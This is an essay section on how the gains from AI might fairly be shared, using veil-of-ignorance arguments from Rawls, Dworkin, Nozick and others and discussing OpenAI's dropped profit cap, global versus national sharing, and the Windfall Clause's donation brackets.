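A related question is whether people judge limits on pay differently from taxes on pay already received. *Fair Predistribution* (Srinivasan, Wang and Valasek, 2025) sets out a plan to study this with 2,500 spectators in the United States and Sweden. As in Almås and colleagues' experiment, each spectator would decide whether the better of two workers should keep all of a $6 bonus. In this study, the workers would press keys as fast as possible. Some spectators would decide before the work and others after it. The workers would learn of the decision only after they finished, so it could not affect their effort.

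If only the final amounts matter, both groups should choose the same splits, and Srinivasan and colleagues predict that they will. If people are instead more willing to equalise pay in advance, a government could find a salary cap easier to defend than a tax with the same effect. The study won't measure support for caps alone, because its policy question gives minimum wages and salary caps together as examples, and a person who likes one and dislikes the other has to give a single answer.

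### Capping a person or capping a profit

A cap on persons limits someone's total income or wealth, whatever its source, while a cap on profit limits what one firm may keep or what one investment in it may pay. Under a profit cap, someone with shares in twenty capped firms could still become enormously rich. A profit cap also takes money from pension funds whose members each own a tiny part of the firm.

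A profit cap has two advantages as a way to share an AI windfall. Investors need only expect a return that justifies the risk, so a high enough cap may discourage few of them. A contract can also name who receives the excess, which answers the levelling-down objection if the recipient uses the money well. The Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge for AI firms, is a softer version that would take a rising share of very large profits but never all of them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* similarly suggests an extra 10 percentage points of tax on gains above $1 trillion, but treats rates near 100% as confiscation.

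### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

In March 2019, OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, announced a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit would control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive up to an agreed multiple of their stake, and everything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected lower multiples later. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cap as "single digits" by 2021.

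Microsoft's terms became public in May 2026, during the trial of a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, about seven times as much. A footnote showed the figure growing by 20% a year from 2025. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* adds that it would also rise with inflation. At 20% a year, $92 billion becomes about $190 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten, so a limit growing this fast restrains investors only if the company grows even faster.

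The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had succeeded on a vast scale, because the nonprofit would have received the money above it. If all the caps together came to $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received none of a total payout of $300 billion, 70% of $1 trillion, and 99% of $30 trillion. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* describes a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit most of the rest.

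OpenAI's leaders had defended the cap in these terms. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, quotes Altman saying in 2020 that capturing all future value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In 2023 he told Congress that binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees.

Two years later, in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but "doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make a windfall for any one firm less likely. Obsolete replies that the caps only affect investors if OpenAI does extremely well, so nobody would fight to remove them unless they saw a real chance of that.

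Both points can be right, because a cap that rarely applies can still greatly reduce the average return. For example, an investment might have a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of returning only the stake. Its average return is about 11 times the stake, but a cap of 100 times would reduce that to about 2. So even an investor who thinks the extreme case is unlikely has good reason to want the cap removed.

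The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have blocked the change, but in October 2025 they let it proceed on conditions about safety and governance. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, and the nonprofit received a 26% stake. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board chair's announcement of the new structure, does not mention the cap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that hundreds of billions of dollars in value passed from the nonprofit to investors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). Musk's suit failed because he filed it too late (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), so the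 verdict did not address whether the change betrayed OpenAI's mission.

The first investors accepted the cap in 2019, when they could hardly know whether OpenAI would ever earn enough to reach it. By 2025 investors had a much better idea of what the cap might cost them, and they could make their funding conditional on its removal. The nonprofit would have held returns above the cap for the public's benefit, but the public had only the nonprofit's board and two state officials to bargain on its behalf.

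## Whose position is unknown: a citizen's or anyone's in the world?

OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, while Senator Sanders's fund would belong to the American public. Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance can't settle which of these groups should share AI's gains, because the result depends on whose life the chooser might turn out to have. Experimenters usually choose the possible lives without discussing the choice. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, a student could only take the place of one of the five people in the room, and the example society had no foreigners.

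Suppose AI companies paid $100 billion a year into a fund. Shared equally, it would give each of 340 million US residents about $294, or each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $12. Someone who could be anyone in the world has a 4% chance of being a US resident, so a fund for US residents gives them a 4% chance of $294, which also averages $12. The worldwide fund pays the $12 for certain, so anyone risk averse would prefer it. It would also reach poorer people, to whom a dollar means more. With logarithmic utility, $12 matters as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as $600 does to someone living on $50,000.

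Widening the veil from citizens to everyone in the world can send all of the money abroad. Suppose the example society has a neighbouring country of 100 people who earn 10 each and whom AI has not affected. The Floor rule sends 600 to the displaced people, who have 20 each without it. If the chooser might also be one of the neighbours, the same 600 does more good across the border, where it raises everyone from 10 to 16. The neighbours would still be poorer than the displaced people, so a chooser who had logarithmic utility or cared only about the worst-off would send the neighbours all 600.

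### Rawls's reasons for starting with one society

Rawls designed the difference principle for a single society, which he imagined as closed to others. Samuel Freeman, in a chapter on Rawls titled *The Law of Peoples*, compares this to economists assuming perfect competition to isolate what they want to explain. Freeman's deeper reason for the focus on one society is that people can't opt out of their own society's laws, and without some society they would have no property, language or developed ability to reason. Trade with other countries is useful but voluntary.

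In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls uses a second original position to work out how countries should treat one another. The parties represent whole peoples, and they do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. They want above all to keep their institutions just. They agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties and honour human rights, and they accept a duty to help "burdened" societies, which lack the traditions, skills or resources to run decent institutions. The duty ends when a society can manage its own affairs. After that, Rawls sees no injustice in one people being much richer than another.

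Rawls supported the cut-off with an example. Two decent countries start equally rich, but one industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it for the second's benefit, but a principle without a cut-off would do so for as long as the gap lasted. He also believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, citing Japan, which prospered with few natural resources, and Argentina, which struggled with many.

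### The case for a worldwide veil

The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge accepted much of Rawls's theory and argued that it applies to the whole world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains, Beitz held that trade and investment already join countries in one scheme of cooperation, so people behind the veil should not know their nationality, and the difference principle should protect the worst-off people anywhere. Pogge compared nationality to race and social class, which people are also born into and do nothing to earn.

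Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, notes that it hardly matters whether a person is born in Kansas or Iowa, but matters enormously whether she is born Mexican or American. He argues that even Rawls's representatives of peoples would agree to some sharing. His test case is a tax on natural resource use that would raise up to 1% of world output for the poorest. In 1994 that came to about $270 billion, or $270 for each of the poorest billion people. A $2 tax on each barrel of oil would have raised a sixth of that amount.

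A representative who cares even slightly about her people's standard of living should accept this tax, since a sum of money matters more to a poor country that gains it than to a rich one that loses it. If she cares only slightly, she would also mind little if her people had to pay. A representative who cares only about just institutions would have no reason to oppose the tax. Rawls thus needs to assume that peoples have no interest in being richer once their institutions are secure. Pogge finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which institutions matter because of what they do for individuals.

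Rawls replied in 1999 that a worldwide principle with a target and a cut-off might differ little from his duty of assistance. But if the poorest people in one just society are worse off than the poorest in another, and a transfer would help them without making either society unjust, Beitz would require the transfer, whereas Rawls was indifferent to it.

AI weakens Rawls's example of the two countries. The pastoral country chose its path and could have saved more. A country whose translators and clerks lose their foreign customers to an American chatbot made no comparable choice, and better political institutions might not have saved those jobs. Rawls did say that peoples should correct cooperative organisations that have unjustified effects on distribution. But in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge objects that the representatives of peoples agree only on rules of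 good conduct, not on a standard for judging global institutions. Global institutions include the rules on patents and on which country may tax a company's profits.

Freeman's point about coercion is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel hold that a state owes its citizens a justification for inequality because it forces its laws on them, and no world government does this. Nagel still thinks rich countries should prevent starvation, as a matter of humanity. Critics reply that poor countries can't realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization, and that border guards coerce the people they turn away. Simon Caney thinks it is a mistake to make justice depend on shared institutions, since two people with the same abilities and needs should not fare differently merely because they were born into different systems.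 For anyone who agrees with him, the worldwide veil is the only fair one. Someone who accepts Nagel's view has a reason to help the neighbouring country in the example, but not to give it a share of the windfall.

### Which countries may gain and lose

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) combines estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI can do with employment data for 141 countries. Rich countries are considerably more exposed to AI than poor ones, and Europe and Central Asia are 50% more exposed than Sub-Saharan Africa. As with individual workers, exposure can bring gains or losses. A country where most people farm has fewer jobs that AI could replace, but also less work that AI could speed up.

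A country can also be exposed to AI through its workers abroad. Tajikistan's own jobs are less exposed than average, but Murugan puts the money that workers in Russia send home at 37% of its national income. Because Russia is highly exposed, counting those payments raises Tajikistan's exposure above the average. Ruan cites a 2021 warning by Korinek and Stiglitz that AI could undo the strategy of developing through cheap labour, and notes that poorer countries have less of the infrastructure needed to benefit from AI.

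People in richer countries use AI more. Anthropic (2025) scored each country's use of Claude relative to its working-age population, with 1 meaning proportionate use. Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. After adjusting for differences in tasks, people in low-use countries also handed over whole tasks more often than people in high-use countries, who worked with the model more interactively. Anthropic warns that AI's benefits may concentrate in already rich regions and reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up. These figures cover only Claude, so they may miss people who use cheaper or local models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

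Profits are likely to be more concentrated than use. According to *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and nearly all of the leading AI companies, so their governments decide how to tax them. Tension between those countries could widen the gap. In the model of *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026), countries that lag in AI lose 4 to 8.8 times as much welfare from geopolitical fragmentation as countries that lead in it. They lose more largely because the model assumes that they depend more on imported AI equipment and can borrow less.

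A national floor may therefore be out of reach where it is most needed. Suppose AI displaces 20 people in a country of 90, cutting each of their incomes from 50 to 20, while the other 70 still earn 50 because the gains went to owners abroad. Even if the country shared all its income equally and at no cost, each person would have only about 43. No rule its citizens could choose behind a national veil of ignorance would restore everyone's old income.

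### A share in return for the risk

Sharing AI's gains worldwide can also be defended as compensation for risk, without a veil of ignorance or a common government. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of work and might, if something went wrong, destroy humanity. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk, so they conclude that fairness gives her a claim to part of the benefits if things go well. Under their more general Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially where nobody could make up for the harm afterwards. They add that a careless version of the principle could discourage useful experiments.

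The girl's claim doesn't depend on anyone not knowing their position. Even if she knew that she would never own a share in an AI company, and the owners knew exactly how rich they would become, the owners would still have put her life at risk. Her claim does depend on the danger being real, so someone who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe has no reason to accept it. A company could also reply that cheaper medicine will compensate her without any transfer, provided the medicine reaches her village.

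The principle also does not determine the amount of compensation. If people are paid whatever they would accept for running the risk, a rich person would usually ask for more dollars than a poor one, and most of the money would go to rich countries. Equal payments require the further moral claim that every life counts the same.

Bostrom and colleagues make a separate argument from ignorance. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, so most parties, being risk averse, would do better with an insurance-like scheme that shares some of the gains. They extend this to power, since most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. This argument would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. But the ignorance is real rather than imagined, so it can fade as people learn more. Their text dates from 2018, and the leading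 companies are now in a few countries. The governments of those countries therefore have less reason to join such a scheme, though the argument from risk has not weakened in the same way.

### What a tiny share could buy

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would guarantee everyone on Earth a minimum income of $40,000 a year. In 2017, 5% of world output would have paid each person about $530. They estimate that output would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Hanson has argued that once machines reach human-level intelligence, the economy might double every year or even every month.

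If a single rich country with an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, gave 0.1% of its output to the world, each person would get less than $4 a year. If its economy grew a thousandfold, the same share would give each person nearly $3,700. Bostrom and colleagues think that at that level, whether the country gives 0.1% or 10% matters much less than whether it gives anything at all. They call the outcome they want "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

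This makes the dispute between Rawls and Pogge matter much less, because a country that rich could satisfy either of them with a small share of its income. But countries may not pay even a small share. Pogge's tax would have cost 1% of world output, and governments have not adopted it in the three decades since he proposed it.

### Would people in rich countries pay?

Surveys suggest that voters are more willing than governments to redistribute money globally. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked 40,680 people in 20 countries about a global carbon price that would fund an equal cash payment to every person. Most supported it strongly. The average person in the United States and Europe would lose money, so the team surveyed another 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Three-quarters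 of the Europeans and half of the Americans supported the plan even though they knew what it would cost them.

People may tell an interviewer what sounds generous, so the team ran a list experiment. Respondents said how many policies on a list they supported, without saying which, and only some saw a list that included the plan. The difference between the two groups' average counts shows how many people support the plan without exposing anyone's opinion. *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports no sign that people had exaggerated, and majorities were willing to sign a real petition. In another test, respondents compared political programmes with and without the plan. According to CNRS News, a progressive candidate who backed it would not lose a significant number of votes in any of the countries and could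 gain 11% of voting intentions in France.

These answers are better evidence of impartial concern than the American poll on AI companies' stock, because most supporters in that poll could expect to gain, while most supporters in rich countries in these surveys expected to pay. But they may also have supported a carbon price because it slows climate change, which harms them too, and a fund for AI's gains would not offer them that benefit. Fabre and colleagues also found widespread support for more foreign aid and for a wealth tax that funds low-income countries, where that motive is absent, but none of these surveys asked about AI. An American who accepts a modest rise in the price of petrol to slow climate change might still object to receiving $12 from an AI fund instead of $294.

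### Future generations, animals and digital minds

The chooser might also not know when they will live. Rawls thought each generation must save for later ones until just institutions are secure, and may then stop. He took a similar view of aid to other peoples. Pogge's tax would fall most heavily on resources that will soon run out and on pollution that lasts for centuries, to protect the poorest people of the future as well as today's.

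Whether to spend AI's gains now or save them depends on how rich later generations will be. Investing one year's $100 billion at a return of 3% above inflation would pay everyone now alive about 37 cents a year without touching the principal. If AI makes future people far richer than today's, someone who didn't know when they would be born would rather spend the money now. They would want to save it if they feared that growth would stop or a few owners would keep the gains.

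Bostrom and colleagues extend their argument about cheap generosity to animals. A government that cares only slightly about animal welfare may allow factory farming while the country is poor and end it once the cost becomes trivial, but a government that doesn't care at all will never end it. They also think that some future AI systems might be sentient, and that these digital minds could be cheap to copy and eventually outnumber all others. They do not place digital minds behind the veil. If someone did, and digital minds outnumbered people 99 to 1, a chooser with an equal chance of being any of them would have a 1% chance of being human.

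## Why should a choice that nobody made bind anyone?

The ten owners in the example society might accept that they would have picked the Floor rule if they had not known their own position. They could still ask why this should cost each of them 110, since they do know their position and never agreed to the rule. What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance matters to these owners only if an imagined agreement gives them a reason to pay.

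### Dworkin's objection

Years before he proposed his insurance test, Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract is in itself a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their interests when they signed, but a hypothetical one is not. OpenAI's profit cap, for example, bound its first investors until the parties changed the terms.

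Suppose a man does not know what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, a founder might once have promised half of any future fortune in return for a guaranteed income. Now that she has the fortune, she can say that she was lucky not to be offered that deal and is not bound by it.

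Presumed consent does count in some cases. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it, because the doctor is acting on what the patient wants at that moment. That reason doesn't apply to the founder, who can be asked and refuses.

It also doesn't help to say that the floor was in her interest. Dworkin distinguishes what is in a person's interest before an event from what turns out to be in their interest. Someone with a betting ticket on a horse that is unlikely to win might do well to sell it before the race for twice what it cost, but that does not make it fair to take the ticket for the same price when the horse is about to win.

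A defender of Rawls could say that the veil only stops people from bargaining for rules that favour themselves. Dworkin replies that if a rule without a floor is obviously unfair, we can reject it for that reason and don't need the veil. If it is not obviously unfair, he argues, the veil does more than prevent unfair bargaining, because it makes people ignorant so that caution leads them to choose a floor, and the owners can object to that.

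### Reasons instead of promises

Rawls thought that people already accept the conditions of the original position as fair limits on an argument about justice, or would accept them after reflection. He never claimed that anyone had promised anything. On this view, the thought experiment is a way to find out which reasons count in such an argument.

Dworkin illustrates this use with a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. Telling him that he would have agreed beforehand to stop is a way of pointing out that only someone with money on this hand could object. The reason to stop is the missing card. The corresponding reason for a floor might be that the translator did nothing to deserve her loss and had no way to insure against it. If an owner can answer that reason, the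 veil gives him no further reason to accept the floor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* gives the imagined agreement a larger role, similar to that of the rules of inference in a mathematical proof. The axioms supply the reasons, but nobody can derive the theorem from them without the rules. The comparison is less convincing because Harsanyi and Rawls both used the veil and reached different conclusions. The veil is more reliable for ruling options out, since nearly every version of it rejects No sharing unless the chooser hardly minds risk.

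The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks self-interested choice behind a veil distracts from the real justification, which is that people with a sense of justice could accept the principle. His own test asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. Someone left with 20 under No sharing has a stronger complaint than an owner left with 290 under the Floor rule, so the Floor rule may pass his test without a veil. Dworkin's later insurance test also needs a defence of this kind, because nobody bought the policies and the premiums can only be a guide to what is fair.

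### Nozick's answer for the owners

An owner can object to such a choice on grounds other than self-interest. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), argued that it is a mistake to divide wealth as if it had appeared from nowhere, because things "come into the world already attached to people" who are entitled to them. His theory of ownership, excerpted as *Distributive Justice*, has three principles. The first covers how people may acquire things nobody owned, the second how they may transfer them, by exchange or gift but not by theft or fraud, and the third how to correct past violations. If everyone is entitled to what they hold under these principles, the distribution is just, however unequal.

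Nozick asks readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution they think best. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, and he earns $250,000 over the season when a million people come to watch. Everyone who paid was entitled to the 25 cents, and everyone else still has what they had before. Nozick sees no way for the result to be unjust, and infers that a society can preserve a favoured pattern of incomes only by constantly interfering with what people do.

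Nozick also argues that people behind the veil could never choose a theory like his. Suppose students have taken an exam but have not seen their marks, and must agree on how to divide the total. They would probably divide it equally. From self-interest alone, they would have no reason to prefer the examiner's marks to the same marks in reverse order, with the best student's mark going to the worst student. Similarly, someone behind the veil would see no difference if a founder and a translator in the example society swapped incomes. Nozick concludes that people who choose this way will treat all wealth like manna from heaven, so using the veil assumes from the start that how people came to have their wealth doesn't matter.

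This is a good objection to treating the veil as a neutral test, but it does not show that the owners are entitled to all of their 400. Nozick says he can criticise Rawls without a finished theory of entitlement, because Rawls is wrong if any such theory is right. The owners do need a finished theory to justify keeping the full 400, and Nozick left the details of all three of his principles open. His view also has consequences that few opponents of a tax on AI would welcome. He puts taxing earnings from work on a par with forced labour, which would condemn the taxes that fund existing unemployment benefits. Many of the spectators who divided other people's earnings took a middle position, letting better work earn more but evening out differences that came from luck.

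### Whose work is in an AI system?

Under Nozick's theory, people who make something are entitled to it if they "bought or contracted for" everything they used that belonged to others. AI firms bought their chips and hired their staff, but they also used published research and text written by millions of people, most of whom signed no contract with them.

The investors' claim rests on risk. Someone who puts $10 million into a firm with a 5% chance of success must receive $200 million if it succeeds to break even on average, so a rule based only on the firms that succeed would underpay investors as a group. But this argument supports only the return that made the risk worth taking. Investors have to rely on their contracts to claim everything above that. The translator's career was also at risk, and nobody offered her shares in exchange.

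Staff have a claim to the pay and shares that their employers agreed to give them. How much more they can claim depends on what would have happened without them. If a rival would have released a similar system six months later, the first team gave the world access six months sooner, which may be worth a great deal but much less than AI as a whole.

Universities and governments paid for much of the earlier research. Scientists who published their results gave them away, and on Nozick's view a gift leaves the giver with no claim. Taxpayers did not choose to give, so they are more like investors. But they paid for knowledge that anyone could use, and they can collect their return through ordinary taxes on whoever profits from it. Their claim is also limited to the country that funded the research, so it would favour a retired American farmer over an Indian call-centre worker whose job AI has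 taken.

The writers' claim depends on whether they own their published words in a way that firms had to respect. Nozick noted that libertarians disagree about copyright and patents. If writers do own their words, firms that copied them without permission have not met his condition, and he allows redistribution only to compensate for past injustice. If they don't, the firms' title is more secure, but a firm that defends free copying has little ground to complain when a rival copies its model.

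Putting an amount on this claim is difficult. An AI system would work equally well without any one writer's text, but it would not exist if all writers' text were removed. Firms never had to bargain with writers as a group, so no price exists for their contribution. An equal payment to the whole public is a workable substitute, although it overpays people who never published anything and underpays novelists.

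These points weaken the owners' claim to the whole 400, but they do not show that a society should spend the money on a floor. Suppose research and text account for a fifth of the owners' income, and the society shares that fifth equally at no cost. Everyone receives 8, and the displaced people have 28 instead of the 50 they would have under the Floor rule. A translator whose published translations helped to train the system that replaced her can claim a share as a contributor, but a call-centre worker who wrote nothing that a firm copied can appeal only to need and bad luck, which are the reasons the veil highlights.

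### Real uncertainty instead of a veil

An actual agreement would answer Dworkin's objection, and people might reach one if they really could not foresee how they would fare. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe people choosing the rules for their later collective decisions. Nobody can tell whether those decisions will go for or against them, so nobody gains by asking for a rule that favours one class or group. Their own interest leads them to rules that suit the average member, as card players can agree on the rules of a game before the cards are dealt.

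A later chapter, *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, applies this to income. A person who may have good and bad years would gain from a scheme that took money in good years and paid it out in bad ones. Since private insurers can't sell such cover, people would want the state to provide it. The chapter compares them to two hunters who agree how to share the catch before they set out. If they wait until after the hunt, the one who brings home more will credit his skill and resist a split he would have accepted that morning.

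Some writers on AI believe that rapid change is putting everyone in the position of not knowing how they will fare. The faster the world changes, the less a person's present income predicts their future one, so even a well-paid lawyer should expect an income closer to the average. Machines and new weapons have ruined prosperous occupations before. Countries can also lose their lead, so an American might have to consider the average income of the world, not just the United States. Anyone who took this seriously would want a decent guaranteed minimum out of self-interest, and the more change they expected, the more they would want it.

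People do know less than they think about where they will end up, but their uncertainty doesn't give them all the same odds. A lawyer who owns a lot of shares may lose her job to AI and still grow richer because of it. The founder of a leading AI firm can't be sure that it will beat its rivals, but she can be fairly sure that she will never need a guaranteed minimum.

Buchanan and Tullock wrote that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into distinct classes, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are made, though they thought some movement between groups would be enough to make it apply. Wealth in the United States is already concentrated in few hands, and a household that lost its wages would have to rely on the shares it owned.

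### How much knowledge an agreement can survive

People can agree on a floor even if they know something about their own chances. With logarithmic utility, moving from 20 to 50 raises utility almost three times as much as falling from 400 to 290 lowers it. A person therefore prefers the Floor rule to No sharing unless they are at least 2.8 times as likely to become an owner as to be displaced. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, that threshold rises to about 32 times. The next table shows which of the four rules is best for each of five people, using invented chances.

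| Person | Chance of becoming an owner | Chance of being displaced | Best rule (logarithm) | Best rule (coefficient of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows nothing | 10% | 20% | Floor | Floor |
| Engineer with some AI shares | 30% | 15% | Floor | Floor |
| Early employee of an AI firm | 60% | 5% | No sharing | Floor |
| Founder of a leading AI firm | 97% | 1% | No sharing | No sharing |
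| Translator without savings | 0% | 60% | Highest floor | Highest floor |

The engineer knows a good deal about her prospects and still wants the same rule as someone who knows nothing about theirs. The translator and the founder, at the two ends of the range, want different rules. The translator wants more than the Floor rule gives, because she expects to need the money and will never pay an owner's share, while the founder wants a rule that gives nothing.

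These two failures have different effects. If everyone must consent and they cannot agree, No sharing continues. The founder can therefore keep a rule that favours her by refusing to consent, without persuading anyone to adopt it.

### When to fix the rule

The early employee was once in the engineer's position, and the engineer may one day be in the founder's. As people become more certain of their position, some who would have agreed to pay have to be made to. Likewise, the translator's insurance premiums rise as her risk becomes clearer.

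Agreeing early also costs less in expectation. A founder who sees a 1 in 10 chance that AI will make her rich expects to give up 11 for a floor that costs each owner 110. Once she is rich, the same floor costs her the full 110. So the best time to settle a sharing rule is while most people who might earn large profits still think they probably won't. That time has probably passed for the founders of today's leading firms, but it may not have passed for most engineers, people who have yet to start companies, or countries that don't know whether they will host the industry.

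People who decide early don't know how large the gains will be, but they can define the income floor as a share of average income and fund it with a tax on profits above a set level. If no windfall comes, nobody pays that tax.

Even an early vote would not be unanimous, and Buchanan and Tullock explain why no large group should expect unanimity. As a rule requires more people to agree, each person can expect less harm from decisions made against their wishes, and none if everybody must agree. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, especially once the last few people realize they can hold out for better terms. People usually do best with a rule somewhere between letting one person decide and requiring everyone to agree. Some owners would therefore be outvoted, and children not yet born would have no vote. For them the agreement is as hypothetical as Rawls's, so the case for making them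 pay has to rest on the fairness of the floor itself.

Buchanan and Tullock also warn against letting ordinary majority votes set the amount. A majority can tax a minority at no cost to itself, so they expect it to redistribute more than people would have wanted beforehand, and not necessarily to the poor. They conclude that people may prefer to write the insurance into a constitution. A sharing rule for AI could follow this advice by requiring a large majority, such as two-thirds, to change the formula. That would protect owners from a majority that wanted to take everything, and protect displaced people if owners later bought enough influence to win a simple majority for repeal.

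## How do developers' sharing plans compare with what people would choose?

By December 2026, AI developers, researchers and a US senator had all proposed plans for sharing AI's gains. The evidence on what people choose without knowing their own position suggests four questions to ask about each plan:

- Does it guarantee a floor? Most laboratory groups chose one, and so would a moderately cautious person who follows Harsanyi.
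- Does the payment grow with the gains? Nobody knows how large the gains will be, and a payment fixed in dollars could become trivial beside average income.
- Whom does it cover? A citizen behind the veil and a person who could be anyone in the world would want different answers.
- Did its backers fix it early, and can anyone enforce it? Founders lose less by agreeing before they know they have won, and OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns after the company had become valuable.

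The case for a floor is the strongest of these. No experiment has tested whether people want a floor that rises with average income, so we have only arguments to go on for the question about growth. We cannot use the veil to settle whom a plan should cover, but we can check whether it covers the people its backers say it is for.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if these ever become enormous. Most of the group worked at Oxford University, and OpenAI was among the funders. The donation depends on a firm's yearly profit before tax, measured against the output of the whole world. They offer these rates as an illustration:

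| Part of the firm's yearly profit | Share the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of world output | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of world output | 20% |
| Above 10% of world output | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax, so a firm that earns more always keeps more. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1% of world output, and they found no firm in history that had earned more than 1%. They included the 1% rate partly because a firm that has already made small payments will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

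Their example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm donates nothing from its first $268 billion of profit, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It donates $488 billion in total, just under 10% of its profit.

That comes to about $49 a year for each of 10 billion people, in a world where average output per person would be $26,800. A displaced person in the example society loses $30,000 a year, about 600 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of recipients open, and the money would do far more good if it went only to people in need, but even then nobody would be guaranteed an income.

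The donation grows steeply with the gains. A firm that earned half of the world's output would owe about $5,800 for every person alive. But the total also depends on how many firms share the profits, even though displaced workers might be just as badly off either way. One firm earning 5% of world output would owe about $217 per person, while five firms earning 1% each would together owe $12 per person, because none of them would reach the 20% rate.

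### Taxes, evasion and the date of signing

Governments could tax these profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax has more democratic legitimacy, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the donation. In an earlier and shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) argue that a pledge needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority, and that it can send money abroad, which national taxes rarely do. These are good arguments for a call-centre worker in India, but weaker ones for a displaced American, whose government can tax every firm, including those that would never sign.

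Firms might also try to evade the pledge by assigning profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. A firm could also sell its AI system to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling the system for what it was worth. The hardest case they consider is a firm so powerful that it can defeat or ignore the courts, which is also when the pledge is worth most. They suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit, but they admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

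Company directors must also be able to justify the pledge to their shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts should judge a pledge's cost as it looked on the day it was signed, as they do with share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year. Granting them was reasonable because nobody knew then what they would be worth.

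By one estimate, the pledge had an expected cost of $649 million in present value for a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015. The same method gives an expected cost of about $340 billion for a firm near success, with a 20% chance of owing that sum every year starting in ten years. Directors who could easily have defended the pledge in 2019 might not be able to defend it once their firm looked likely to succeed.

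### When would competing firms sign?

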